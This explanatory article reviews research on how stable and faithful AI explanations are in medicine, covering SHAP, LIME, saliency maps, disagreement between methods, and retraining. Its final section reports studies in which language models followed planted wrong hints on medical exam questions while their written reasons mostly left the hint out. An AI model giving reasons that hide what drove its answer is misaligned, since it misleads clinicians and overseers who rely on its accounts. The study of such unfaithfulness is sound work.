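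Random noise is a fairer test of everyday use. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, added slight noise to 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly. With all three explanation methods they tested, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. However, the overall shape of the maps did not change much, so a radiologist who looks at the general area of a highlight would probably notice less change than the 30% figure suggests.

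A fair test must also check that the prediction has not changed, since a new prediction may need a new explanation. Schäfer, Vanek and Wiese, in *Quantifying Explanation Stability and Robustness*, build this condition into a measure that they apply to a model predicting deaths among stroke patients. They average the changes in explanation over many slightly altered cases, which shows typical behaviour better than the worst case does.

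### Why a gradient can change when the prediction does not

Many saliency maps score each pixel by its gradient, the rate at which the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. Gradients can be unstable, as in a hypothetical ward model that calculates one danger score from lactate and another from respiratory rate, then outputs the larger.

At first the lactate score is 0.61 and the respiratory score is 0.60, so the output, which is the higher of the two, is 0.61. A tiny change in lactate would alter the output but a tiny change in respiratory rate would not, so the gradient attributes the output entirely to lactate. When the respiratory score rises to 0.62, the output rises only to 0.62, but the gradient now attributes it entirely to respiratory rate.

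For a smooth model f and a small change δ in the input, the general rule is

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) \approx \nabla f(x)^{\top}\delta, \qquad \nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta$$

where ∇f is the list of gradients and H, the Hessian matrix, describes the model's curvature. The change in the prediction depends on the slope, while the change in the explanation depends on the curvature. Where a model is gently sloping but sharply curved, the explanation can change a great deal while the prediction hardly moves. With thousands of pixels, many tiny effects can also cancel out in the prediction and still add up in the gradient.

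Common neural networks join many flat pieces, so they have many sharp bends like the one in the ward model. *SmoothGrad* (2017) notes that nothing in the usual training encourages gradients to vary smoothly. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats it as uncertain whether the resulting noise reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the explanation method.

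In the ward model, the gradient is faithful both times because the model itself switches which input it relies on. Ghorbani and colleagues similarly blame the network's fragility rather than the saliency methods, which correctly measure its sensitivity at each point. But a nurse who sees only one explanation would wrongly conclude that the other reading hardly matters. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that a developer looking for errors may want to see every abrupt dependence, while someone trying to understand the underlying condition needs the influences that hold across similar cases.

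SHAP would handle this case better because it compares the patient with a reference value instead of measuring a slope at one point. If both danger scores have a reference value of 0.10, the Shapley values hardly change. Lactate's falls from 0.26 to 0.255, and respiratory rate's rises from 0.25 to 0.265. Respiratory rate still overtakes lactate, though, so a screen that shows only the order would suggest a bigger change than has occurred.

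### Settings that change the answer

SHAP's scores depend on the reference population, the group that the background sample represents. Suppose a model uses only lactate and predicts a 30% risk for a patient. If replacing her lactate with values from ordinary ward patients lowers the average prediction to 10%, lactate's score is 20 points. With values from intensive care patients, whose lactate is often high, the average might fall only to 25%, giving a score of 5 points. Both scores are correct, but they compare her with different groups. Two hospitals using the same model but different reference populations could therefore see different scores for the same patient, with nothing on the screen to explain why.

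LIME's kernel width involves a similar choice. A narrow kernel describes how the model treats patients very much like this one, while a wide kernel averages over a more varied group. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how quickly explanations can change for a variant of LIME:

$$L = \frac{\text{steepest slope of the model}}{2\sigma}$$

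Halving the width doubles this limit, so explanations that are more specific to the patient may also be less stable. A strongly curved model needs a narrow kernel, but *Green LIME* (2025) notes that users often do not know the model's shape and that researchers still disagree about how to choose the width. A narrow kernel also wastes samples, because variations far from the patient add almost no information, and those close to the patient may be too few for a reliable fit.

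Using more samples brings the result closer to a fixed answer but takes more computing time. Changing the reference population or kernel width changes that fixed answer, so more computing will not reconcile results produced with different choices.

### How often repeated SHAP runs disagree

Hwang and colleagues tested repeated runs of SHAP on four public datasets, two about credit, one about diabetes and one about income. They trained five kinds of model, from a single decision tree to an FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. For each case they kept the trained model fixed and ran SHAP five times, with a new background sample of 100 people each time, which gave them ten pairs of explanations to compare.

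They compared the explanations in several ways. One measure was the straight-line distance between the two sets of scores. Another, based on the Jaccard index, looks only at which inputs make the top three:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one run lists lactate, respiratory rate and blood pressure, and another lists respiratory rate, blood pressure and heart rate, they share two of the four inputs named, so J is 0.5. J is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Because J ignores the order within the top three, the researchers also used rank-biased overlap, which compares whole rankings and gives the most weight to the top. For larger numbers of runs, *BayLIME* uses Kendall's W, which measures the agreement among all the rankings as one number from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

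The table shows results for the FT-Transformer with randomly drawn background samples.

| Dataset | People | Inputs | Pairs of runs with a different top three | Pairs with a different leading input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

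The top three inputs commonly change in all four datasets, but often only because the third and fourth inputs have swapped places. A change in the leading input is more serious, and how often it happens varies greatly between datasets. In Give Me Some Credit, which concerns borrowers who fall seriously behind on payments, the five runs disagreed on the leading input for 67.7% of the people tested, compared with 11.4% in the diabetes data.

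The explanations looked stable when measured by distance, as the share of pairs that exceeded the researchers' threshold rounded to 0% in the main comparisons. They call this an "illusion of stability", but the contrast with the changes in the top-three lists is partly due to the thresholds. Under their formula, the scores for Give Me Some Credit had to move by about 12 percentage points in total distance to count as unstable, a large movement in a dataset where only 6.7% of borrowers fell behind. A single replacement in the top three was enough to count as a change in the list. Both results can hold if many inputs have small, similar scores, because slight movements would then reorder them, and this reordering is what matters to anyone who reads only the list.

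Larger background samples reduced the disagreement. In Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with a different top three fell from 49% with 100 people to 19% with 1,600. In the diabetes data, it fell to about zero when the software used all 313 people in the training data. In German Credit, some models still had a different top three in 9% to 13% of pairs even with the full training data, probably because 16 inputs have too many combinations to examine. Computing time is one reason to use small samples. With 100 background people, explaining 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each.

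The researchers also summarised the training data with K-means, an algorithm that replaces many people with a few typical profiles. Repeated runs then agreed much more closely with each other, but often differed from the explanation based on the full data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the K-means explanations had a different top three from the full-data explanation, compared with 6% for random samples. A hospital that checked only for repeatability would have preferred the K-means version.

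In a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 inputs, which is closer in scale to a large hospital model, the top three inputs differed in 78% to 84% of pairs, and the top input differed in 34% to 38%. These figures suggest that a hospital with a large neural network can't assume its lists are repeatable. They don't apply directly to eCARTv5, because some SHAP software uses the structure of decision trees to avoid sampling combinations of inputs.

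### Accuracy does not guarantee stable explanations

In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) tested whether models that perform well in validation also have stable global explanations, which rank inputs by their importance across all cases. They randomly split each of 25 public datasets into training and test data 100 times and compared the results.

The rankings were often unstable, and less stable than the models' predictions. On one genetic dataset, a method based on random forests scored over 0.9 on a 0-to-1 scale of agreement between its own rankings, while all the other methods scored below 0.3. Simple models were not always more stable than complex ones. No method was the most stable on every dataset.

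Gan and colleagues found no general link between accuracy and stability. Within individual datasets, more accurate methods were usually no more stable, and the relationship was statistically significant in only two. One of these was a special case in which neural networks did very badly on both measures. No method was significantly more stable on the datasets where it was more accurate. The study could have missed a modest link, since it had only about a dozen datasets for each type of prediction task and the results varied widely. But a hospital has no reason, based on these results, to treat good accuracy as evidence of stable explanations.

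The experiment trained a new model for each split of the data, so some of the instability came from differences between models. The SHAP reruns are therefore stronger evidence of what happens when a hospital keeps one model and explains it again.

### Whether unstable explanations only reflect uncertain forecasts

Breeden, who writes mainly about lending, thinks that critics of LIME and SHAP have misunderstood the problem. He argues that explanations are unstable near decision boundaries because the forecasts there are uncertain. In his view, a lender should first ask whether the forecast is usable. If it is, a local explanation will be stable enough. Otherwise, the lender should use a simpler model, since there is no point in explaining an unusable forecast.

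This advice is sensible. If a change of one heartbeat per minute moved a patient's predicted risk from 20% to 60%, her doctor should worry about the prediction before its explanation. But the evidence is less convincing for the stronger claim that instability is just forecast uncertainty. It comes from four artificial mathematical functions, with no data from real patients or borrowers, and it relies on measures that are closely related by construction.

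One of Breeden's measures of instability correlates almost perfectly with one of his measures of uncertainty. He calls the instability measure "Lipschitz", but it is the steepness of the model's output, not the rate at which the explanation changes. His uncertainty measure is the spread of the model's outputs after small random changes to the inputs. As his own derivation shows, for small changes

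$$\text{spread of outputs} \approx \text{size of the changes} \times \text{steepness of the model}$$

so the two measures have to rise and fall together. A steep linear model would count as unstable under this definition, although its gradient is the same for every patient.

A more relevant comparison is between how much the slopes vary around a case and how badly a straight line fits the model there. The correlations are again very high, between 0.95 and 0.99. But a poor fit shows only that the model is curved, and a curved model could still predict outcomes perfectly. Breeden also measured how much the top inputs overlapped between neighbouring cases, which is closest to what a nurse would see change. This overlap should fall as uncertainty rises, but its correlation with the spread of outputs was slightly positive, between 0.07 and 0.30.

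Hwang and colleagues provide a partial test on real data. They compared confident predictions (a probability above 90% or below 10%) with uncertain ones (between 40% and 60%). Explanations generally varied more for the uncertain predictions, as Breeden would expect. But confident predictions also had unstable explanations, and in the Give Me Some Credit dataset some models' explanations varied more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

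The most striking case is a German Credit applicant whom the model rated a bad risk with a probability of 94%. In one run, the top three inputs were the amount of credit, existing credits and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, the state of the current account and credit history. No two of the five runs had the same top three. Near-ties do not fully explain this, since the score for existing credits ranged from 0.4 to 8.4 percentage points. This case is extreme, but the typical applicant in the dataset had three inputs that made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

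Breeden could answer that a probability of 94% can be unreliable, because a model can be confidently wrong about an applicant unlike anyone in its training data. Hwang and colleagues did not calculate his measures of uncertainty. The decision boundary may also lie outside the 40% to 60% range. Where only 6.7% of borrowers fall behind, a lender might refuse applicants at a predicted risk of 10% or 15%, so some of the "confident" predictions could be close to the lender's cut-off.

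Breeden's account is much weaker for repeated runs on the same case. The model's forecast and its uncertainty are identical in every run, but the proportion of top-three lists that changed fell from 49% to 19% when the researchers enlarged the background sample. That difference must come from the explanation software. A lender could follow Breeden's advice and keep only its most reliable forecasts, but still send an applicant reasons that depended on which 100 borrowers the software happened to draw.

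## Why explanation methods and retrained models disagree

A hospital that removes all randomness from its explanation software can still get a different list of reasons when it switches explanation methods or updates its model. Explanation methods define an input's importance in different ways, so two of them can disagree about a patient without either being wrong. Equally accurate models can also rely on different inputs, in which case faithful explanations of them will differ.

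### Different definitions of importance

Suppose a ward model is a weighted sum that adds 10 percentage points of risk for each extra unit of lactate and 1 point for each extra breath per minute. The average patient has a lactate of 1.5 and a respiratory rate of 18. A new patient has a lactate of 1.0 and a respiratory rate of 28. Three common methods give her readings these scores:

| Method | What the score measures | Lactate | Respiratory rate |
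|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of one more unit | +10 | +1 |
| Gradient times input | That effect multiplied by her reading | +10 | +28 |
| SHAP | Effect of her reading compared with the average patient's | −5 | +10 |

All of these scores are correct. The gradient puts lactate first because one more unit of it would raise her risk more than one more breath per minute would. SHAP gives lactate a negative score because hers is below average, which lowers her risk. LIME in its basic form would match the gradient because it would recover the model's two weights. The gradient also depends on the unit of measurement. If the laboratory reported lactate in milligrams per decilitre, its gradient would fall from 10 to about 1.1, but its SHAP score would still be −5.

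Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed a data scientist who had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal. One showed bankruptcy contributing to the refusal, and the other showed it favouring approval. The data scientist thought the prediction could be trusted only with the first explanation. But both could be right if the applicant had never been bankrupt, because a bankruptcy would have hurt the application and not having one helped it.

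Some disagreements come from error. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, which found that a saliency method called Guided Backpropagation mostly traced the edges in a picture, whatever the network had learned. If Guided Backpropagation's map differs from another method's, that is probably because it is not explaining the network.

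### How much the methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues turned data scientists' descriptions of disagreement into six measures. Suppose one method ranks respiratory rate, lactate, blood pressure and heart rate, in that order, and all four raise the patient's risk. A second method ranks respiratory rate, lactate, heart rate and oxygen saturation, but lactate lowers the risk while the other three raise it.

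| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Inputs on both lists | 3 of 4 |
| Rank agreement | Inputs in the same position on both lists | 2 of 4 |
| Sign agreement | Inputs on both lists with the same direction | 2 of 4 |
| Signed rank agreement | Inputs with the same position and direction | 1 of 4 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of chosen inputs in the same order | 3 of 3 |
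| Rank correlation | Similarity in the order of chosen inputs, from −1 to 1 | 1 |

For the last two measures, the chosen inputs are respiratory rate, lactate and heart rate. The same two explanations agree perfectly or hardly at all depending on the measure, so saying that two methods "agree 75%" means little without naming the measure.

The researchers applied six explanation methods to models trained on criminal justice, credit, news and photographic data. For a neural network that predicted criminal defendants' risk scores, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for at least some defendants. Random sampling explains little of the disagreement between methods, because the researchers ran LIME and SHAP with enough samples that adding more would barely change the results.

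Some pairs of methods agreed consistently. The plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of a case, and gradient times input agreed well with integrated gradients. Their definitions make this unsurprising. For a model that is a weighted sum of its inputs, SmoothGrad gives exactly the plain gradient, and integrated gradients with a reference value of zero gives exactly gradient times input. Much of the disagreement between the other pairs therefore probably arises because the methods are defined to compute different quantities.

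Disagreement was similar or stronger for neural networks than for logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so each method may make different errors. Disagreement was also stronger for news text, where most pairs of methods ranked fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.

On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues think the size of the regions may matter, but the two correlations come from different pairs of methods, which could also explain the gap. A radiologist looks at areas rather than the exact ranking of thousands of pixels.

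### What data scientists do about it

Papers on explainable AI often cite Krishna and colleagues' finding that 84% of practitioners encounter disagreement between explanation methods. Elangovan and Ting attribute it to a "large practitioner study". The figure is 21 of 25 data scientists, whom Krishna and colleagues recruited through groups and mailing lists on explainable machine learning at three US technology and financial companies. None was interviewed as a clinician, and people on such lists are more likely than most to compare several methods. The result is good evidence that specialists are familiar with disagreement, but it is little help in estimating how often a hospital would notice it.

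A second study also had 25 participants, 12 of whom had been interviewed. Participants compared pairs of explanations that the researchers had chosen for their strong disagreement, and said which one they would rely on. They chose SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in only 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third how well the explanation matched their intuition. Some participants simply said that LIME or SHAP was usual for tabular data.

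Choosing between explanations by intuition favours those that seem plausible over those that are faithful to the model. If a model has wrongly learned that asthma protects pneumonia patients, for example, the faithful explanation will look odd, and a data scientist who prefers a more sensible-looking one will miss the error.

The paper also reports that 12 of the 14 participants (86%) who said they encountered disagreements in their daily work used ad hoc rules or were unsure how to resolve them. Seven of the 12 relied on personal preferences, such as a favourite method or good documentation, and five had no clear approach.

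### Equally accurate models that use different inputs

The same explanation method can produce different explanations when the model changes. Many models often fit the same data about equally well, especially when inputs carry overlapping information. This is called model multiplicity.

Suppose that lactate and respiratory rate always rise and fall together in a hospital's records. On a common scale where the average patient scores 0 on both, three models could predict risk like this:

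| Model | Predicted risk | SHAP score for lactate | SHAP score for respiratory rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 + 20 × lactate | 20 | 0 |
| B | 10 + 20 × respiratory rate | 0 | 20 |
| C | 10 + 30 × lactate − 10 × respiratory rate | 30 | −10 |

The scores are for a patient at 1 on both scales. Every model gives her a 30% risk, and no test on the hospital's records could distinguish the models. Yet respiratory rate is irrelevant in model A, decisive in B and protective in C. The difference matters when a patient arrives with raised lactate and normal breathing, because model A then predicts a 30% risk, B 10% and C 40%.

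In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) proved that, in a simple linear model, stronger correlation between two inputs widens the range of weights that fit almost equally well. They then measured the effect on two credit datasets and one of car insurance claims. For each dataset, they trained 100 copies of the best model they had found, changing only the random seed. They also collected the best 36 of 1,224 models of different types and settings. They explained every model with the same SHAP samples, so any difference between explanations had to come from the models.

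The table shows how often two models had different top three inputs for the same person, counting a change of direction as a difference. A contradiction means that an input in one model's top three had the opposite direction in the other model.

| Dataset | Seed only: different top three | Seed only: contradiction | Best 36 models: different top three | Best 36 models: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
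| UCI Credit Card | 51.1% | 2.3% | 79.4% | 36.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 35.6% | 2.4% | 59.9% | 11.1% |
| Safe Driver | 43.4% | 0.2% | 76.6% | 13.0% |

Changing the seed often altered the list but seldom reversed an input's direction. Contradictions were much more common among the 36 models, but these had also trained on different splits of the data, so the increase cannot be due to the type of model alone. If a lender accepted half of its applicants, two models would disagree on the decision for about 4% to 13% of people. Many more people would therefore get the same decision from both models but with different reasons.

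The results give limited support to Breeden's claim that unstable explanations reflect uncertain forecasts. In the credit card and insurance data, how much the models' predictions for a person disagreed was almost unrelated to how much their explanations disagreed. In Give Me Some Credit, the two were weakly to moderately related in the direction Breeden would expect. A lender that discarded its uncertain forecasts would therefore not reliably get rid of conflicting explanations.

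Thackshanaramana B (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, attributes most of these disagreements to differences in model type. Across 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons, models that made the same prediction ranked their inputs substantially differently (a rank correlation below 0.5) 35.4% of the time. Decision-tree models generally agreed with one another but agreed much less with linear models.

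The proposed reason for the disagreement is that inputs interact. In the first ward example, 10 of the 35 points came from the combination of lactate and respiratory rate. A decision tree can learn that combination, but a purely linear model has to spread its effect over the separate inputs, however much data is collected.

This account of why trees and linear models differ is convincing, but the preprint counts two models as agreeing when they make the same yes-or-no classification. Predicted risks of 55% and 95% could both count as "high risk", and it would not be surprising if their explanations differed. The type of model also cannot explain the disagreements that Brunet and colleagues found when they changed only the seed.

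### Retraining on new data

Developers retrain models as patients, treatments and recording practices change. In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) studied how retraining affects explanations. In their example, a loan applicant learns that her low salary was the main reason for a refusal, so she finds better-paid work. By the time she reapplies, the lender has updated its model, and her credit score now matters more.

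The researchers trained neural networks on data about national life expectancy, home loans and personal income. They retrained the life expectancy network with later years of data added, and the other two with slight random noise added. The table shows how often a case kept the same top three inputs, with the same directions of effect, after retraining.

| Method | Life expectancy | Home loans | Income |
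|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 18% | 7% | 62% |
| LIME | 27% | 18% | 86% |
| SHAP | 13% | 19% | 65% |
| SmoothGrad | 91% | 90% | 96% |

The income data had only six inputs, so the lists had fewer ways to differ. The test is strict, since one replacement counts as a complete failure. In the life expectancy data, SHAP kept an average of 58% of the top three inputs with their directions unchanged. Some of the change in LIME and SHAP explanations may come from the methods' own sampling. SmoothGrad did best, probably because averaging over similar cases removes local detail, but the experiment did not test whether its explanations were faithful.

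Meyer and colleagues also derived a limit on how far a model's parameters move during retraining. Leaving out a small constant, it is

$$\text{change in parameters} \le \sqrt{\frac{L\,d}{\gamma}}$$

where d is the distance between the old and new data, L describes the model's sensitivity to its inputs, and γ is the strength of weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters. Making the penalty four times as strong halves the limit. In the experiments, stronger weight decay and smoother models did make explanations more stable, with similar accuracy.

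One recommendation for developers is to fine-tune an existing model, which means continuing its training from its current parameters, instead of starting again. Fine-tuning kept the parameters closer to their old values. With moderate weight decay on the life expectancy data, they moved by 1.53 on average, compared with 3.50 after full retraining. But the gradients, which are the explanations here, changed by 0.122 after fine-tuning and 0.150 after full retraining, a much smaller difference. With the strongest weight decay, the gradients changed less after full retraining than after fine-tuning. The two experiments also trained for different lengths of time, so the evidence that fine-tuning preserves explanations is modest.

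In the closest medical test, *Agree to Disagree* (Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, 2022) repeatedly trained the same type of network to detect oedema (excess fluid) on chest X-rays, changing only the random seed. Accuracy stayed at about 76%, but the consistency of the SHAP explanations was only 33%.

This does not mean that two thirds of each map changed. To measure consistency, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks a SHAP map came from:

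$$\text{consistency} = 1 - 2\,\lvert \text{classifier accuracy} - 0.5\rvert$$

Consistency ranges from zero, when the classifier is always right, to 100%, when it can only guess. A consistency of 33% means that it was right about 83% of the time. Some of the differences it used could be too faint for a doctor to notice, although the researchers found visible changes over the lungs and heart as well as in the background.

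The paper contrasts the 33% with 94% for support vector machines, an older type of model whose training involves much less randomness. The 94% comes from handwritten digits, a far easier task than reading X-rays. But no neural network scored above 22% on the digits, so the gap remains when both types of model do the same task.

Fluid in the lungs usually leaves several signs on an X-ray, so two networks could rely on different signs that are equally valid. The networks could also be relying on spurious correlations, as Watson and colleagues worry.

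### What an update means for a hospital

After a supplier updates a ward alert, the alert may be as accurate as before but list different reasons for the same patients. Nurses who learned that the alert usually responds to lactate would have to relearn what to check. A patient's record would also need to state which version of the model produced the reasons, or nobody could reproduce them later.

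Different explanations after retraining may reflect real differences in how the models behave, as Hwang and colleagues point out, so they are not necessarily a fault. To check, a hospital would have to explain the old and new models' predictions for the same patients, using the same method, settings and background sample. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) uses a similar design for models that differ only in their training settings. It explains all of them on the same 200 patients, and for logistic regression it uses a form of SHAP with no randomness, so the differences in those explanations must come from the models.

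If the model has changed, its overall accuracy is not enough to show that the change is harmless. In the example with models A, B and C, the hospital would need to test the models on patients whose lactate is high but whose breathing is normal. Its records may include few of these patients, but they are the ones whose treatment could change if one model replaced another.

### Earlier tests of X-ray maps

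Researchers doubted saliency maps in radiology well before 2026. Elangovan and Ting summarise a 2021 study by Arun and colleagues, *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, which examined whether maps stayed similar across trained networks. The XRAI method gave its most repeatable maps with the InceptionV3 network design but performed differently with DenseNet-121. Maps from different network designs agreed poorly.

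In *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (2022), Saporta and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. All seven were significantly worse than the radiologists at locating findings, and the gap varied by disease. This is a good reason not to use saliency maps to locate disease, but a poor match with a radiologist does not prove that a map is unfaithful to the model. Watson and colleagues describe pneumonia models that had learned to recognise a metal token on the X-ray, which revealed the hospital where the image was taken. A faithful map would have highlighted the token and so matched the radiologists' markings poorly.

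Later benchmarks have not identified a best explanation method. Elangovan and Ting cite a 2024 study by Duan and colleagues in which the ranking of eight methods changed with the network, the data and the test. Another 2024 benchmark, by Klein and colleagues, covered 17 methods and 20 quality measures and found that conflicts between the measures made the rankings unreliable.

### How the choice of map changes apparent stability

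Elangovan and Ting asked whether the stability of a network's explanation maps depends on the method used to draw them. They took three networks already trained to recognise everyday photographs, DenseNet201, ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3, and trained them to sort chest X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. They first trained only the final layer of each network on the X-rays, then fine-tuned the whole network.

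They compared each network's maps from before fine-tuning with its maps from near the end of it, when all three networks had a ranking accuracy above 0.99. They used only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that every network classified correctly at both stages, to exclude changes in the maps caused by corrected mistakes.

Their main measure was intersection over union (IoU), the Jaccard index applied to areas instead of lists of inputs. It divides the area highlighted on both maps by the area highlighted on at least one.

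Suppose two maps each highlight six squares of an X-ray, with four squares in common. Together they cover eight different squares, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 4/8, or 0.5, even though each map shares two thirds of its area with the other.

The researchers used two related methods. LayerCAM weights each point of the network's internal image separately, while Grad-CAM++ uses more complex gradient information to weight whole layers of features. The table gives the IoU for the two networks that changed places.

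| Class | LayerCAM: DenseNet201 | LayerCAM: InceptionV3 | Grad-CAM++: DenseNet201 | Grad-CAM++: InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.833 | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.622 |
| Pneumonia | 0.711 | 0.774 | 0.677 | 0.606 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.617 | 0.775 | 0.615 | 0.688 |
| COVID-19 | 0.825 | 0.720 | 0.818 | 0.404 |
| Lung opacity | 0.695 | 0.767 | 0.691 | 0.725 |
| Weighted average | 0.699 | 0.777 | 0.690 | 0.643 |

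On average, InceptionV3 looked more stable than DenseNet201 under LayerCAM but less stable under Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 was the least stable under both, at 0.519 and 0.383. Elangovan and Ting conclude that nobody should call a network's explanations stable without naming the explanation method.

The reversal is weaker than the averages suggest. Within individual classes, the two networks' ranking reverses only for pneumonia. The averages also give tuberculosis more than half of the total weight, to compensate for its rarity, although it makes up only 4.2% of the test images. InceptionV3's entire lead under LayerCAM comes from that class. In the paper's significance test, the lead is only 0.019, which the researchers call negligible.

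The choice of explanation method affects InceptionV3's stability much more than DenseNet201's. For COVID-19, InceptionV3's score falls from 0.720 to 0.404 when Grad-CAM++ replaces LayerCAM, while DenseNet201's falls only from 0.825 to 0.818. The researchers hypothesize that DenseNet201 is steadier because each layer receives information from all the earlier ones.

They also recommend that developers prefer networks like DenseNet201 when explanations matter. The recommendation is premature because their position paper tested two closely related methods on one task, apparently with one training run per network. Watson and colleagues' results suggest that another random seed could have produced noticeably different maps.

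The scores also depend on the brightness threshold at which an area counts as highlighted. The researchers set it at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the six-square example, the two lost squares might have faded from 0.21 to 0.19 while the two new ones brightened from 0.19 to 0.21. The maps would look almost the same to a radiologist, and lowering the threshold to 0.15 would raise the IoU from 0.5 to 1.

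The experiment also differed from an update to a working tool. The earlier maps came from networks whose internal layers had not yet been trained on X-rays, and a hospital would not install a tool at that stage. Updating a finished tool might change its maps much less. Elangovan and Ting's advice to name the method would still apply, because a hospital that tested a tool with LayerCAM would not know how stable the maps were under Grad-CAM++.

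## Reasons written by language models

Clinicians who use AI at work use general chat tools more often than clinical ones. When they ask a chatbot for a diagnosis, the explanation is prose instead of a heat map or a list of scores, and the same language model usually writes both the diagnosis and the reasons. Prose is easy to read, and a doctor can check many of the claims in it. But a model can give the same answer with different reasons each time, and its reasons can leave out whatever changed the answer.

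### How a model produces its reasons

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it calculates a score z for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. T is the temperature, which controls how random the draw is. When T is near zero, the software almost always draws the most likely token.

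Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, a model has a 95% chance of naming sepsis as the ward patient's diagnosis and a 5% chance of naming another. For its first reason, it has a 50% chance of citing lactate, 30% fast breathing and 20% low blood pressure. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 raises the chance of naming sepsis to about 98.5% and changes the chances for the three reasons to 57%, 28% and 15%. Two runs would then agree on the diagnosis 97% of the time, but because the probability is spread more evenly across the reasons, two runs that both chose sepsis would start with the same reason only 43% of the time.

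All three reasons may be true of the patient, and a doctor who explained a diagnosis twice might also change the order. But a reader who sees only one run can't tell that the next would have listed breathing first.

A temperature near zero removes most of this randomness, but the output remains sensitive to wording. Each token's probability depends on all the text before it, so rewording the question or listing the laboratory results before the vital signs can change the explanation. An early difference also affects later reasons, because the model continues from the first one it wrote.

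### Why the reasons need not match the computation

A language model's explanation of its answer is the output of many numerical operations, not a record of them. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such an explanation is not guaranteed to give the true reason for the answer, because it is just another series of probable tokens. A model trained on large amounts of medical writing can produce a conventional justification for a sepsis diagnosis regardless of how it reached that diagnosis.

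Reasons that a model writes after its answer come too late to have influenced that answer. Many models instead write out intermediate steps before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought. These steps become part of the input for the answer, so they can affect it, and they often improve accuracy. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the steps still may not represent how the model reached its answer. Users often don't see the full steps. Some products show only a summary by a smaller model or a label such as "analysing".

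### The hint test

Researchers can test written reasons without reading the model's internal calculations. They change the input and watch the answer:

1. Give the model a case several times, and record its answers and reasons. The repeats show how often the answer changes by chance.
2. Add a hint, such as a line claiming that option B is correct, and leave everything else alone.
3. Count how much more often the model now chooses the hinted answer.
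4. Where the answer has moved, check whether the written reasons mention the hint.

For example, a model might diagnose sepsis in all ten runs of the ward case. The doctor then adds that she suspects a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung), and the model diagnoses an embolism in nine runs out of ten. If its reasons cite only fast breathing and low oxygen, they omit her suspicion, which is what changed the diagnosis. The model may be right to take her suspicion into account, since it is legitimate evidence, but she would mistake the model's answer for an independent second opinion.

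Passing the test proves little, because reasons that mention the hint may still omit other influences on the answer. If the hint doesn't change the answer, the test gives no information about the reasons.

A related test removes a fact cited in the model's reasons and checks whether the answer changes. Its results are harder to interpret because medical signs overlap. For example, a model might diagnose sepsis whenever at least two of three signs are present, and accurately list all three as its reasons for a patient who has them all. Removing any one sign leaves two, so the diagnosis stays the same and the model scores zero, even though its explanation was faithful.

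### Tests on medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) applied the hint test to three commercial models, using 100 questions from MedQA, a dataset in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The table shows the results when the hint pointed to a wrong answer.

| Model | Chose the hinted wrong answer | Fall in accuracy | Reasons mentioned the hint |
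|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

The hint was blunt, and developers train these models to follow users' instructions, so the fall in accuracy probably overstates how easily an ordinary clinical conversation would mislead them. The models' failure to acknowledge the hint is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness. The researchers used a keyword search to find acknowledgements, which could have missed subtle ones but agreed with their own reading of a sample. Claude acknowledged the hint more often but still followed it.

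The order of the answer options mattered much less. Afolabi and colleagues showed the models three example questions whose correct answer was always B, then a question whose correct answer was not B. The models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues found that such patterns could sway models, so results from older models do not always carry over to newer ones. Models newer than the three in the table may also respond to hints differently.

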